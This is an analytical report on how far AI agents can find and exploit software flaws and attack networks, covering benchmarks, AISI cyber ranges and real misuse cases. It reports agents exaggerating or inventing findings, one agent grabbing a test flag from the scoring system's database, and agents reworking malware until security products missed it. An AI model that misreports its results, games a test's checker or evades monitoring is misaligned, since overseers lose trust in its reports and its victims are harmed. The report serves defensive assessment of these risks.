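A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and moves cryptocurrency without a person approving each payment. Its code and balance are public, so researchers can copy both, attack the copy, and measure what a thief would have taken.

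In late 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working with Anthropic, collected 405 smart contracts that attackers had robbed between 2020 and 2025. Ten models together robbed copies of 207 of them, worth $550 million. Some of the original thefts may have been in the models' training data. Of 34 contracts that attackers robbed after the models' training data ended, three of the models robbed copies of 19, worth up to $4.6 million. Two contracts accounted for 92% of that value, so the total depends heavily on which contracts were in the set.

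Counting the money taken also shows differences between models that a success rate would score the same. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 both exploited one flaw, but GPT-5 took $1.1 million and Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, because Opus 4.5 attacked many more places where the flaw occurred.

All of these contracts had a flaw, as in a capture-the-flag task, so the researchers also ran two models on 2,849 new contracts with no known flaws. Each model found two flaws, worth $3,694 together. The results for GPT-5, the cheaper model, were as follows.

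| Quantity | Amount |
|---|---|
| Contracts searched | 2,849 |
| Average cost per contract | $1.22 |
| Total cost | $3,476 |
| Flaws exploited | 2 |
| Cost per success | $1,738 |
| Average takings per success | $1,847 |
| Average profit per success | $109 |

About one contract in 1,400 yielded money, an average of $1,847 each, so the expected revenue from one attempt was $1,847 / 1,424.5, or about $1.30, against a cost of $1.22. The search was only just profitable, and with two successes it could easily have lost money. One flaw was worth about $2,500, and without it the search would have lost about $2,300. The same flaw would have been worth nearly $19,000 a few months earlier, when the contract held more money.

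The simulation also differs from a real theft. Each agent started with a million units of the blockchain's currency, an enormous sum that a real thief would have to own or borrow if the exploit needed it. A real thief would also compete with others searching for flaws. Four days after the agent found one of the flaws, an unconnected attacker used it to take about $1,000.

The margin has probably grown since then. Cheng and colleagues tested Mythos Preview on 12 contracts that thieves had robbed in 2026. It exploited all 12 and took $35 million, $15 million more than the next-best model. Nobody seems to have repeated the search of contracts without known flaws. Repeating it would give better evidence of an attacker's profits.

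### What different kinds of access add in cost

The patch tests provide the best comparison of open and closed software. Mythos Preview exploited 8 of 18 flaws with the source code (44%) and 8 of 21 without it (38%). The missing source code seems to have made little difference, but the comparison is rough. The flaws and defences differed, and the Windows agent had a live test machine and Microsoft's published list of function names. Measuring the effect of source code would require testing the same model on the same flaws with and without it.

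A patch also narrows the agent's search to the code that changed. Finding an unknown flaw in a compiled program means searching the whole program, and there is little evidence on how well agents do this. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview reconstruct source code from compiled programs and then search it for flaws, checking suspected flaws against the original programs. They say this method found flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems, but they don't report the number of runs, costs or success rates.

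| What the attacker can copy | Best evidence | Known cost | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open source | OpenBSD search | Under $20,000 for 1,000 runs | How returns change in longer searches |
| Compiled program, after a patch | 8 of 21 Windows flaws exploited | $15,700 | The same flaws with source code |
| Compiled program, no patch | Claims by Anthropic | None | Almost everything |
| Device firmware | Claims by Anthropic and a forecast by Heelan | None | A test on a range of devices |
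| Public smart contract | 2 of 2,849 exploited | $3,476 | A larger search with newer models |
| Nothing (hosted service) | Reports by the company XBOW | None | Attempts, failures and human help |

Firmware is the software built into a device such as a router. An attacker has to extract it from the device, then either run it on an ordinary computer that imitates the hardware or buy devices to test on. Carlini and colleagues say Mythos Preview found firmware flaws that gave them full control of smartphones, but again they don't give the costs. Heelan is almost certain that agents built on the models he used could produce working exploits for many routers and cameras in less than a week, but he hasn't tried it. This is plausible because such devices often have weak defences. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues add that owners are slow to patch these devices, so exploits for them stay useful for longer.

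With a hosted service, the agent has to search the live system. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* reports that XBOW, which makes an AI hacking system, submitted over 1,000 flaws in a few months of 2025 through HackerOne, where companies invite outsiders to report security problems. This shows that automated search can work without a copy of the software, at least when the owner allows it. The essay doesn't report how many attempts failed or how much people helped. An attacker without permission would need to avoid detection, and there seem to be no figures for how much that adds to the cost.

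Attackers can still do some of the search offline. Many hosted services run on open-source programs, which attackers can copy and examine for as long as they like, though they can't copy the company's own code and settings.

### The work left to people

People chose nearly all the targets. Carlini and colleagues picked software where memory flaws are common, because their tools can confirm such flaws and the team has experience exploiting them. For the smart contracts, researchers wrote the rules that reduced 9.4 million new contracts to 2,849. One rule required at least $1,000 of tradable money, and another excluded about 15,500 tokens whose owners hadn't published verified source code. Models can do some of this selection. Given 100 known Linux flaws, Mythos Preview selected 40 as potentially exploitable and succeeded in exploiting more than half of those 40.

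Harness design takes less effort with a strong model, as the one-paragraph request to Mythos Preview suggests. But the agents also relied on entry points that people had already written. OSS-Fuzz's contributors wrote them for the 1,000 projects, and the organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge supplied them for its tasks. The organisers didn't score the five tasks in the final that had none. Software that nobody has prepared for fuzzing would take more work, though an agent could probably do much of it.

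How much validation people have to do depends on the type of flaw. For memory flaws, a crash detector does most of the validation. All 112 Firefox reports from Opus 4.6 that Anthropic sent to Mozilla described real flaws. Carlini and colleagues say they have no such near-perfect check for errors in a program's logic, such as one that lets someone log in without a password. Mythos Preview produced many reports of such flaws, but by April 2026 nobody had patched those in web applications, so outsiders couldn't examine them.

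The model's severity ratings also looked better at first than in a later, larger review, which is probably the better guide. In April, experts hired by Anthropic gave the same rating as the model on 89% of 198 reports and came within one level on 98%. By late May, six outside firms had examined 1,752 open-source findings that the model rated high or critical. According to longform.social, the firms found 90.6% valid but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical, so more than a quarter were real but less serious than the model had rated them.

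Checking repairs takes the most human time. Zhang and colleagues had two AI agents write patches for the flaws in the AI Cyber Challenge, at a total cost of $341. Two people then spent two person-weeks checking the patches. Of the patches that had passed every automated test, 38% of one agent's and 46% of the other's were wrong, for instance because they hid the crash without removing its cause.

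### Why repairs fall behind discoveries

This work now delays Anthropic's own campaign. The figures below are Anthropic's, from late May 2026, as relayed by skybrian (2026) in *Project Glasswing*, by the security site Openwall (2026) and by Askayo (2026) in *Project Glasswing Update*.

| Flaws in open-source software | All | High or critical |
|---|---|---|
| Found, by the model's own estimate | 23,019 | 6,202 |
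| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 530 |
| Patched | 97 | 75 |

Anthropic says the bottleneck is the human capacity to sort, report and repair flaws. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked the company to send reports more slowly. Resilient Cyber reports that NIST, the US standards agency, stopped scheduling work on about 29,000 older entries in its public database of flaws.

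In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) finds the small number of patches suspicious and objects that Anthropic won't release the details. The number may be small partly because most of the reports were recent. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes about two weeks to patch on average, but if this average counts only finished patches, it leaves out the slow ones. Schneier's complaint about secrecy is harder to answer, because nobody else can tell what is in the reports until Anthropic releases them. Anthropic has published cryptographic fingerprints of some reports, but these will only let it prove later that it held those files in April.

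Some outside evidence suggests that the increase in discoveries is real. Epoch AI, a research group, counted entries in the public register of flaws and found that the number rated high or critical in June 2026 was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before the Mythos announcement. OpenAI was running a similar effort by then, so the increase can't all be credited to one model. Publicity may also have led more people to search.

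Hardly any of this delay affects an attacker, who doesn't write reports, wait for maintainers or care whether a repair breaks something else. The attacker may need only one flaw that works on a particular victim, not the thousands a defender has to deal with. The attacker can also skip most of the sorting by running each exploit on a copy of the software and discarding those that fail. If one finding in eleven is false, weeding out the false ones this way takes some computing and almost no human time.

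The queue may even help attackers. Someone else can still find a flaw while it waits for a patch, and once the patch appears in public code, attackers can use it to locate the flaw. If the Windows price of about $2,000 per exploit also applied to open-source software, a criminal group could afford to build exploits from a good share of the patches as they came out.

Attackers also have a validation problem, because an exploit often depends on the target's exact version and settings, and the copy they test on may differ from the victim's machine. Cheng and colleagues note that an attacker may get only one attempt, so an exploit that works half the time on a copy may not be good enough. They describe a flaw for which the publicly known exploits worked only by chance, while Mythos Preview wrote one that was almost perfectly reliable. An agent can measure reliability offline by running the exploit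 a few hundred times, but only on versions and settings that the attacker knows about.

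## Tests on simulated networks and loosely specified tasks

A reliable exploit usually gets an attacker into one machine. The attacker then has to find a way through a network they have never seen and can't copy for practice. Researchers can't test AI agents on real companies' networks, so they use simulated ones called cyber ranges.

### A company network with a planted route

AISI's range The Last Ones imitates a small company's network. The agent starts with access to the network and has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. McFadyen and colleagues describe the attack as 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. The work includes stealing credentials, moving between machines and reverse engineering. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours.

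In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. It averaged 22 steps across all attempts, so the seven failures averaged about 18. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. A month later, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed all the steps in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10.

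Ten attempts per version are too few to measure these rates precisely. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good and nine of their 20 attempts succeeded, the newer version would still account for at least six of the nine about 18% of the time.

A long chain also turns small differences in skill into large differences in results. If an agent gets past each step with probability q and has to complete all 32, its chance of finishing is

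q^32

A 30% completion rate requires q to be about 96.3%, and a 60% rate requires about 98.4%. An agent can double its completion rate by cutting its failure rate per step from 3.7% to 1.6%. The real steps aren't equally hard, but this helps to explain how models could go from never finishing to finishing about half the time within months. Longer attacks lower the completion rate, so on a network that needed 64 such steps, the agent with the 60% rate would finish only 36% of the time.

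Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit. AISI expects a larger budget to improve results, which is likely. But the average number of steps completed rises even if only a few attempts keep progressing, so it doesn't show how many stuck attempts would recover.

### An industrial network

AISI's Cooling Tower range includes operational technology, the computers that control physical machinery. Mythos Preview failed to complete the range in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT network in front of those computers, so the result is not evidence of whether it can attack industrial equipment.

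The newer version that AISI tested in May completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, the first completions by any model. These completions are better evidence of improvement than the change from three to six on The Last Ones. They also show that the model could carry out the industrial steps in this simulation.

Success in a simulated range is much weaker evidence about a real power plant. If an agent breaks something in a range, AISI will restore it, but in a real plant even professional testers work by hand to avoid breaking things. Even an attacker who wants to damage the plant would probably try to avoid breaking the wrong thing first and alerting the operators.

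### A hardened network without a planted route

Both ranges were easier to attack than many real networks. They contained a sequence of flaws planted for the agent to find. AISI adds that they lacked active defenders and defensive tools, and that an agent was not penalised for triggering an alert.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, says the range has stronger security controls and no planted attack route. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes three separate groups of Windows systems, for the company's offices, its administrators and its research. The network has automated protection on its computers and a dedicated workstation for administrators. The agent starts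 without a login and has to recover the stored form of the research network's main administrator password.

According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. The earlier GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 completed attempts, and a technical fault cut off a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time.

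The model succeeded in all 12 attempts, so its true success rate on this network is very likely above 78%. Because every attempt was on the same network, the result doesn't show whether the model could break into most networks of this kind.

| Model | Completed attempts that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
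| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Engadget's headline uses GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run is a better guide to what an attacker would pay.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, at about $2.30 per million. If Mythos cost the same per token, a full 100-million-token attempt at The Last Ones would cost $230, not the $12,500 that *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* gives. Mythos succeeded in three of ten attempts, so each success would have cost about $770, counting the failed attempts.

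Several conditions made Zero Energy easier than AISI intended. A misconfigured router let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the company's outer machines. Help Net Security reports that a set of Windows protections, including one for stored credentials, was off because it worked badly in the simulation. This may have helped the models, since attackers often use stolen credentials to move through a Windows network. The machines also lacked patches from September 2026 onwards, though many companies are in the same position.

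AISI tested the models without OpenAI's cyber safeguards, so the results are weak evidence about the public versions. They also don't support the conclusion in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that Astra is better than Mythos Preview at finding attack routes, because AISI compared only OpenAI models on this range. It plans to test other companies' models later.

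Even so, the result is more impressive than completing The Last Ones. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" because the test didn't look for the most these models can do. AISI says a better harness, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could improve the results.

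Sol's failure is harder to interpret. AISI says more time, more tokens or different instructions might have helped. More computing power might therefore close some of the gap between Sol and Astra, but nobody has shown how much.

The British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped AISI review the network's design. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, warns that the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he says the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

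### Detection and response

Zero Energy had automated protection, but no security team read its alerts, investigated odd behaviour or disconnected machines. Haigh therefore says the test provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable team.

The running times suggest that a security team would often have a chance to react. The median run took 15.4 hours, much longer than CrowdStrike's average breakout time of 48 minutes. If each attempt had a 5% chance per hour of being discovered, and discovery ended it, about 45% of 15.4-hour attempts would survive, but only 11% of 42.6-hour ones. Faster models would therefore have a larger advantage on a watched network than the costs in the table suggest. An attacker could also start on a Friday evening, when many small companies have nobody watching until Monday.

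Irregular has tested evasion separately. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on several sets of private tasks.

| Kind of task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Long attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Short network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Short vulnerability and exploit tasks | 85% | 100% |
| Short evasion tasks | 51% | 52% |

Astra more than doubled Sol's success rate on long scenarios but did no better at evasion. This fits the argument about measurable objectives, since an AI company can reward a working exploit much more easily than an intrusion that nobody noticed. But there are only 22 short tasks across all three categories, so the evasion result depends on a handful of them. Astra solved 20 of the 22 at least once and never failed in the other two categories, so the two tasks it never solved must both be evasion tasks. The lack of improvement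 in the evasion average could also reflect the safeguards, the harness or an unlucky choice of tasks.

AISI also let agents attack a staging copy of its own systems, with the same detection systems and defences as the real ones. One basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity as a security event, so buying an alerting product may not be enough. This doesn't show that the agents could have worked unseen, because AISI also ran a more advanced monitor.

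Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports an experiment in which an automated defender closed ports and changed the network's rules during the attack. The attackers' success rate fell to between 0% and 55%, depending on the configuration. Alias Robotics develops an agent harness and has an interest in showing that automated defence works, but even in its own results, attackers succeeded more than half the time in the configuration where the defence was least effective.

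Disruption to ordinary users matters as much as the attackers' success rate, because a defender that closed every port would stop all attacks over the network but also prevent most of the company's work. A convincing test would run the same attacking agent on the same network with and without the defender, simulate employees doing their jobs, and count the interruptions. It would also have to penalise the attacker for being noticed, for example by ending the attempt and changing the passwords before the next one.

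In *Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents*, Kraprayoon, Staes-Polet and colleagues forecast that agents' attacks will be much harder to detect than traditional ones. Irregular's results give this little support so far. They propose, among other things, building decoy systems that attract autonomous attackers. Decoys might work particularly well against an agent that tries everything it finds, because the agent is likely to touch them and real employees have no reason to.

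### Choosing where to look

AISI's agents all knew which network to attack. The cloud security company Wiz worked with Irregular to measure what happens when an agent has to choose between targets. *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* describes ten capture-the-flag tasks, each a test website with a hidden flag and a flaw modelled on a real case. Wiz and Irregular gave the sites to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. An experienced penetration tester had already solved all ten.

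All three models solved the same nine of the ten challenges when pointed at one site at a time. Counting failed runs, six challenges cost less than $1 per success and three cost between $1 and $10. On the three more expensive challenges, the agents succeeded in 30% to 60% of runs, at around $2 a run. With a 30% success rate, five runs would cost about $10 and give an 83% chance of at least one success.

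Wiz and Irregular also list bounties, the rewards companies pay for reports of flaws, totalling $80,300 for seven of the nine challenges that the models solved. Earning that money would cost more than a few dollars, because someone first has to find a site with such a flaw. At $2 a run, a $5,000 bounty would cover 2,500 runs, so an agent searching unfamiliar sites for such flaws would have to succeed more than once in 2,500 runs to make a profit.

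The researchers then asked the agents to find flaws anywhere on the domain that hosted the ten sites. The agents no longer solved all nine challenges, and the flags they found cost 2 to 2.5 times as much, though still between $1 and $10 each. They jumped between sites, tested superficial problems and often failed to follow up promising leads, whereas the human tester narrowed the search when something looked interesting.

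The extra cost would probably be much higher on the real internet, because most sites have no easily exploited flaw. The experiment also measured only the cost of the model, leaving out the costs of developing the agent, adapting it to a target and supervising it.

Some of the failures had little to do with technical difficulty. On one site, the human tester could quickly find a folder that the site's owner had left open. The agents wrote their own lists of likely folder names instead of using a standard tool, and failed whenever the list didn't include the right word. The challenge that no model solved required searching public code archives for leaked credentials, but the agents kept attacking the website directly and never searched them. More runs would have helped with the open folder, because a new run could produce a better list, but would have helped with the leaked credentials only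 if an agent had eventually looked beyond the website.

Wiz also tried an agent on a real incident at one of its customers. The agent started with three folders from an earlier scan and made about 500 tool calls in an hour without finding how the intruder had got in. A human investigator then ran a larger scan and, in about five minutes, found a management page that was open to the internet and still had its default password.

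The comparison somewhat favours the human investigator, who had watched the agent fail and used a list of about 350,000 possible addresses, while the earlier scan had used about 60,000. But the agent could have run a larger scan itself. Instead, it treated the three folders as the whole problem rather than a starting point.

### Open routes and exact goals

All of these agents date from 2025. That autumn, Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* attributed agents' trouble in realistic settings to losing sight of the plan over thousands of actions, forgetting what they had learned about the network, and failing to change course after a dead end. A year later, GPT-6.2 Astra kept experimenting for a median of more than 15 hours on a network without a planted route, so those weaknesses no longer seem to be a firm limit, at least on a small network. Nobody seems to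 have repeated the broad web search with an Astra model, so it is unclear whether agents have improved as much at choosing targets.

Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark also does not prescribe an attack route. It has 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra found several zero-days during the tests, including one in a common browser's JavaScript engine, although Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category, and Irregular says Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets.

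The difficulty labels should be treated with some caution because they are Irregular's predictions. Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones, so the labels evidently didn't predict which challenges would be difficult for that model.

| Test | Did people choose the target? | Did they plant a flaw or route? | Did they set an exact goal? | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
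| The Last Ones | Yes | Yes | Yes | 6 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy | Yes | No | Yes | 12 of 12 attempts |
| FrontierCyber | Yes | No | Yes | 86 of 226 challenges |
| Web challenges, one site | Yes | Yes | Yes | 9 of 10 challenges |
| Web challenges, whole domain | Only the domain | Yes | Yes | Fewer than 9, at 2 to 2.5 times the cost |

Every test in the table had an exact goal. Zero Energy was loosely specified only in that the agent had to work out how to reach the administrator's password. It did not have to decide what was worth stealing. Wiz and Irregular kept the flags even in the broad search so that they could score it. They observed that without a clear sign of success, agents reported more false findings and exaggerated the importance of minor ones.

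An exact goal can also be met in a way the test's designers didn't intend. In one of the web challenges, an agent gave up on the website, found the flag in a database belonging to the test system, and submitted it. The checker accepted the string because it was correct. A thief wouldn't care how the agent got the data, but a researcher measuring skill does, and so would a spy whose agent had broken into the wrong organisation. AISI reports that it has since investigated agents' unsanctioned actions during a comparison of two ranges, covering seven models and 122 runs.

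Researchers could fairly easily test a loosely specified goal on a simulated network. They could fill the network with thousands of ordinary documents, have people who know the business rank them by value to a competitor, and then ask an agent to retrieve the ten most valuable. They could automatically score the agent's choices against the hidden ranking to measure how well it judges value.

### Automated running of live systems

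Heelan suggested watching for a company that fully automates the running of its live systems, as indirect evidence about the later stages of an attack. Zero Energy tests those stages directly, so it is better evidence, but only for a network without a security team.

The two jobs also require very different levels of reliability. The Zero Energy results are consistent with a success rate of 78%, which would satisfy most intruders. A company that wanted to be 95% sure its agent made a serious mistake less than once in 1,000 tasks would need to see about 3,000 tasks in a row without one. If the agent made one serious mistake, the company would need to see several thousand more tasks.

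The engineer's agent has one advantage because its work is easier to score. Monitoring systems already show whether a service is running, how fast it responds and how many requests fail, and an AI company could train a model on those signals in simulated systems. An intruder's agent has no similar measure of whether a defender has become suspicious. A company might therefore automate its operations with a model that is still poor at avoiding detection.

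Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a company has met Heelan's condition, because a firm can call its operations automated while engineers still approve risky changes or take over during unusual failures. AISI's own exercise shows how careful organisations can be, since AISI ran its agents on a staging copy rather than on the systems its staff depend on.

Partial automation would give an earlier warning. Companies could publish the share of outages that agents resolve without an engineer, how often someone has to undo an agent's action, and how much damage the worst mistake caused. Quick improvement in those figures would suggest that agents were getting better at acting when mistakes can do serious damage.

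## Attacks in which people used AI agents

Attackers have already used AI agents against live systems without permission, and the companies that caught them have published first-hand reports of several cases. Simulated networks can't provide the same evidence, because in these cases the victims were real and the attackers decided how much of the work to leave to the agents.

### Espionage against about 30 organisations

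In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a hacking group was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to break into organisations. The company's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) labels the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions.

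The group's harness gave Claude ordinary open-source security tools and kept a record of each attack so the agents could resume after a break. Once a person had entered a target, the agents mapped its systems, looked for flaws, wrote and tested exploits, collected passwords, moved between machines and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80–90% of the tactical work. People still made the decisions listed below.

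| Point in the attack | What people decided |
|---|---|
| Start | Which organisation to attack |
| After the agents had found a flaw and prepared an exploit | Whether to break in |
| After the agents had collected passwords | Whether to use them to go further, especially into sensitive systems |
| After the agents had searched and sorted the data | What to copy out and keep |

Except for the choice of target, each decision came just before a step that is hard to undo on a live system. Professional testers are also most cautious at such points, so the group had a reason to make these decisions itself even if the agents could have made them competently.

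The decisions took people little time. In one of Anthropic's examples, agents worked on a break-in for one to four hours, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the results and approving the exploit. In another, agents worked on a database for two to six hours, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes. At 10 minutes per four hours of agent work, one person could in principle supervise 24 attacks at once.

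In practice the number was probably much lower, because Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. If checking these claims took an extra hour in every four for each attack, the same person could supervise only three attacks. Anthropic doesn't say how often the findings were false, but it considers false findings an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Irregular says that checking the findings slowed the campaign.

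Claude also sorted the stolen data by its value as intelligence, which is hard to score automatically. Anthropic doesn't report how well Claude did this, and a person still approved which data to take.

### Objections to Anthropic's account

The estimate of 80–90% is the weakest part of the account. Anthropic inferred it from the speed, number and pattern of requests, and doesn't say what counts as a unit of work. At peak times the group sent thousands of requests, several per second. Nobody could type that fast, but this shows only that a program was sending the requests, and ordinary scanning software is just as fast. Anthropic also points out that Claude read far more than it wrote, as it would if it were analysing stolen files and not explaining things to a person. That is better evidence, although someone who uploaded large files and asked for short summaries would leave a similar record.

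Even an accurate percentage wouldn't measure how much the people contributed. Choosing the right ministry may take a minute but contribute more than hours of scanning. The estimate also seems to leave out the work of building the harness.

The operation's impact is also unknown, according to IAPS. If a "handful" means five, the group got into about one target in six. IAPS describes the targets as well defended, but adds that the agents could exploit existing gaps such as unpatched systems and default passwords, so the agents may never have faced the victims' best defences.

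Outsiders can't easily check this account, because the public report doesn't include server addresses or code samples that other security companies could look for in their own records. Anthropic says it shared information with the authorities, industry partners and affected organisations. It has a commercial interest in the account, since it argues in the same report that defenders need Claude. Its September 2026 report lists internet addresses for several later attackers, but these don't help anyone check the GTG-1002 campaign.

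These objections are good reasons to distrust the percentage, but they don't suggest that the campaign never happened. The list of decisions that people still made themselves is more useful than the percentage, and Anthropic had less reason to exaggerate it. The group seems to have delegated more than earlier attackers did. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes an earlier extortion operation that also used Claude Code, but people still directed that work closely.

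### A low-skilled attacker and 600 firewalls

Amazon Web Services' *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking attacker, probably one person or a small group looking for money. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, the attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls, which control traffic between a company's network and the internet. The firewalls were in over 55 countries, and the attacker got into about 15 a day. Amazon saw no sign that the attacker exploited a flaw in the devices. The attacker could log in with weak passwords because the owners had left the login pages open to the internet and required no second proof of identity.

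AWS rates the attacker's skill as low to medium. The attacker used models from at least two AI companies to plan attacks, write tools and suggest commands. The attacker entered networks with passwords taken from their firewalls and copied several organisations' complete databases of login credentials. The attacker also targeted backup servers, as criminals often do before demanding a ransom.

Ordinary defences stopped most attempts to go further. The attacker's own notes record failures against patched software and closed ports, and describe one victim's main systems as "well-protected". The models' commands were technically accurate, but when conditions differed from the plan, the attacker couldn't repair a failed exploit or find another way in. Because they didn't need to rob any particular company, they could move on to easier victims, and did.

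AWS worked from files the attacker had left on a public server rather than from an AI company's user records, so it could see the failures as well as the requests for help. But an attacker who leaves files exposed may be less skilled than most, so the case can't show what a careful criminal would achieve with the same models.

### Google's evidence from February and May 2026

The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that groups backed by China, Iran, North Korea and Russia used Google's Gemini models mainly to research targets, write convincing phishing messages and help with code. Google disabled their accounts and other assets, and Gemini refused some requests from one Chinese group. Google had not yet seen government-backed groups achieve "breakthrough capabilities" with AI.

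The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes the first zero-day exploit that Google believes criminals developed with AI. The criminals planned to use it against many users of a popular open-source tool for managing computers. The exploit bypasses the second step of a two-step login, but only for an attacker who already has a valid password. Google warned the tool's maker and thinks this may have prevented the attack.

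Google is highly confident that a model helped find the flaw and write the exploit, though it doesn't think the model was Gemini. Its evidence includes the code's textbook style and an invented severity score. This is much stronger evidence that a model wrote the code than that a model found the flaw, because someone could find a flaw unaided and then ask a model to write the exploit.

The flaw was in the tool's logic. Such flaws are often hard to verify automatically, but this one probably wasn't, because a program can test whether a login works without the second step. Attackers may be able to automate the search for logic flaws that break similarly simple rules.

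Other groups automated the work on a larger scale. The North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test exploits. A suspected Chinese group used agents against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. Google describes how those agents explored the targets and checked for flaws, but does not say whether they got in.

Google also examined PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program that sends Gemini a description of the victim's screen and receives instructions on where to tap. The program can navigate a phone without a person directing each step, but it depends on an outside model, which is the weakness Lohn pointed out. Google disabled the assets behind it.

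### Five later operations

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of them show how differently attackers divide the work between people and AI agents.

| Operators | Targets reached | Work done by AI | Work done by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006: experienced Russian spies | More than 20 organisations targeted, with mail taken from at least eight | Rebuilding malware, phishing, moving through networks, sorting data | Choosing each target and refining the agents' instructions |
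| GTG-50014: suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters, who made some careless mistakes | Data from about 200 customers of one software company, among others | Exploring networks, writing scripts, copying data | Setting general goals, extortion and sales |
| GTG-10007: Chinese-speaking group that included two computing undergraduates | About 50 organisations targeted, at least three breached | Continuous searches for flaws, writing exploits, reconnaissance | Developing the system, reviewing results and taking part in intrusions |
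| GTG-50020: Russian-speaking criminal with experience of breaking into booking and financial companies | About 30 AI companies attacked in four days | Looking for flaws, exploiting them and retesting the results | Setting the targets and demanding payment |
| GTG-50029: one French-speaking political activist | Inside access to at least 14 of 42 targets | Writing exploits and a search engine for stolen personal data | Choosing the targets and directing the agents |

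Anthropic banned accounts and shared information with the authorities and other companies, but it says much less about which of the victims' defences worked. One attacker, GTG-50020, tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and clearly failed.

The Chinese-speaking group, GTG-10007, provides the best evidence for Heelan's distinction between work on a copy and work on a live system. Its agents examined the software of security devices, wrote exploits and tested them on copies in the group's own laboratory. They kept working while the operators were away, and one workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The operators became more involved during intrusions, but Anthropic doesn't say why. They may have distrusted the agents on live networks, or they may have preferred to do that part themselves.

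The Russian spies found a partial way to measure stealth. Their agents watched whether security products detected the group's malware and, if so, changed the malware until they no longer detected it. This automates testing against known products, but not against human defenders. Anthropic says such attackers could, "at least in theory", get past new detections faster than defenders can deploy them.

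Several attackers also avoided paying for their computing. The French activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use a model and bill the key's owner. Some of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used a victim's key for about three weeks. Attackers with stolen keys pay almost nothing for tokens, so token prices barely affect whether an attack is profitable. They are limited instead by the supply of working keys and the risk that an owner or AI company notices and blocks them.

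### Where most attackers use AI

These cases are unusual, as Anthropic acknowledges. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives a broader view based on 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 69% used Claude to develop tools such as malware, but only 54 (6.5%) used it to move through a victim's network.

The proportion of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The score adds together the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible harm. An account can therefore score highly without a known victim, so the rise doesn't show how much more successful attacks became. Guru and colleagues say that better detection may explain part of the rise.

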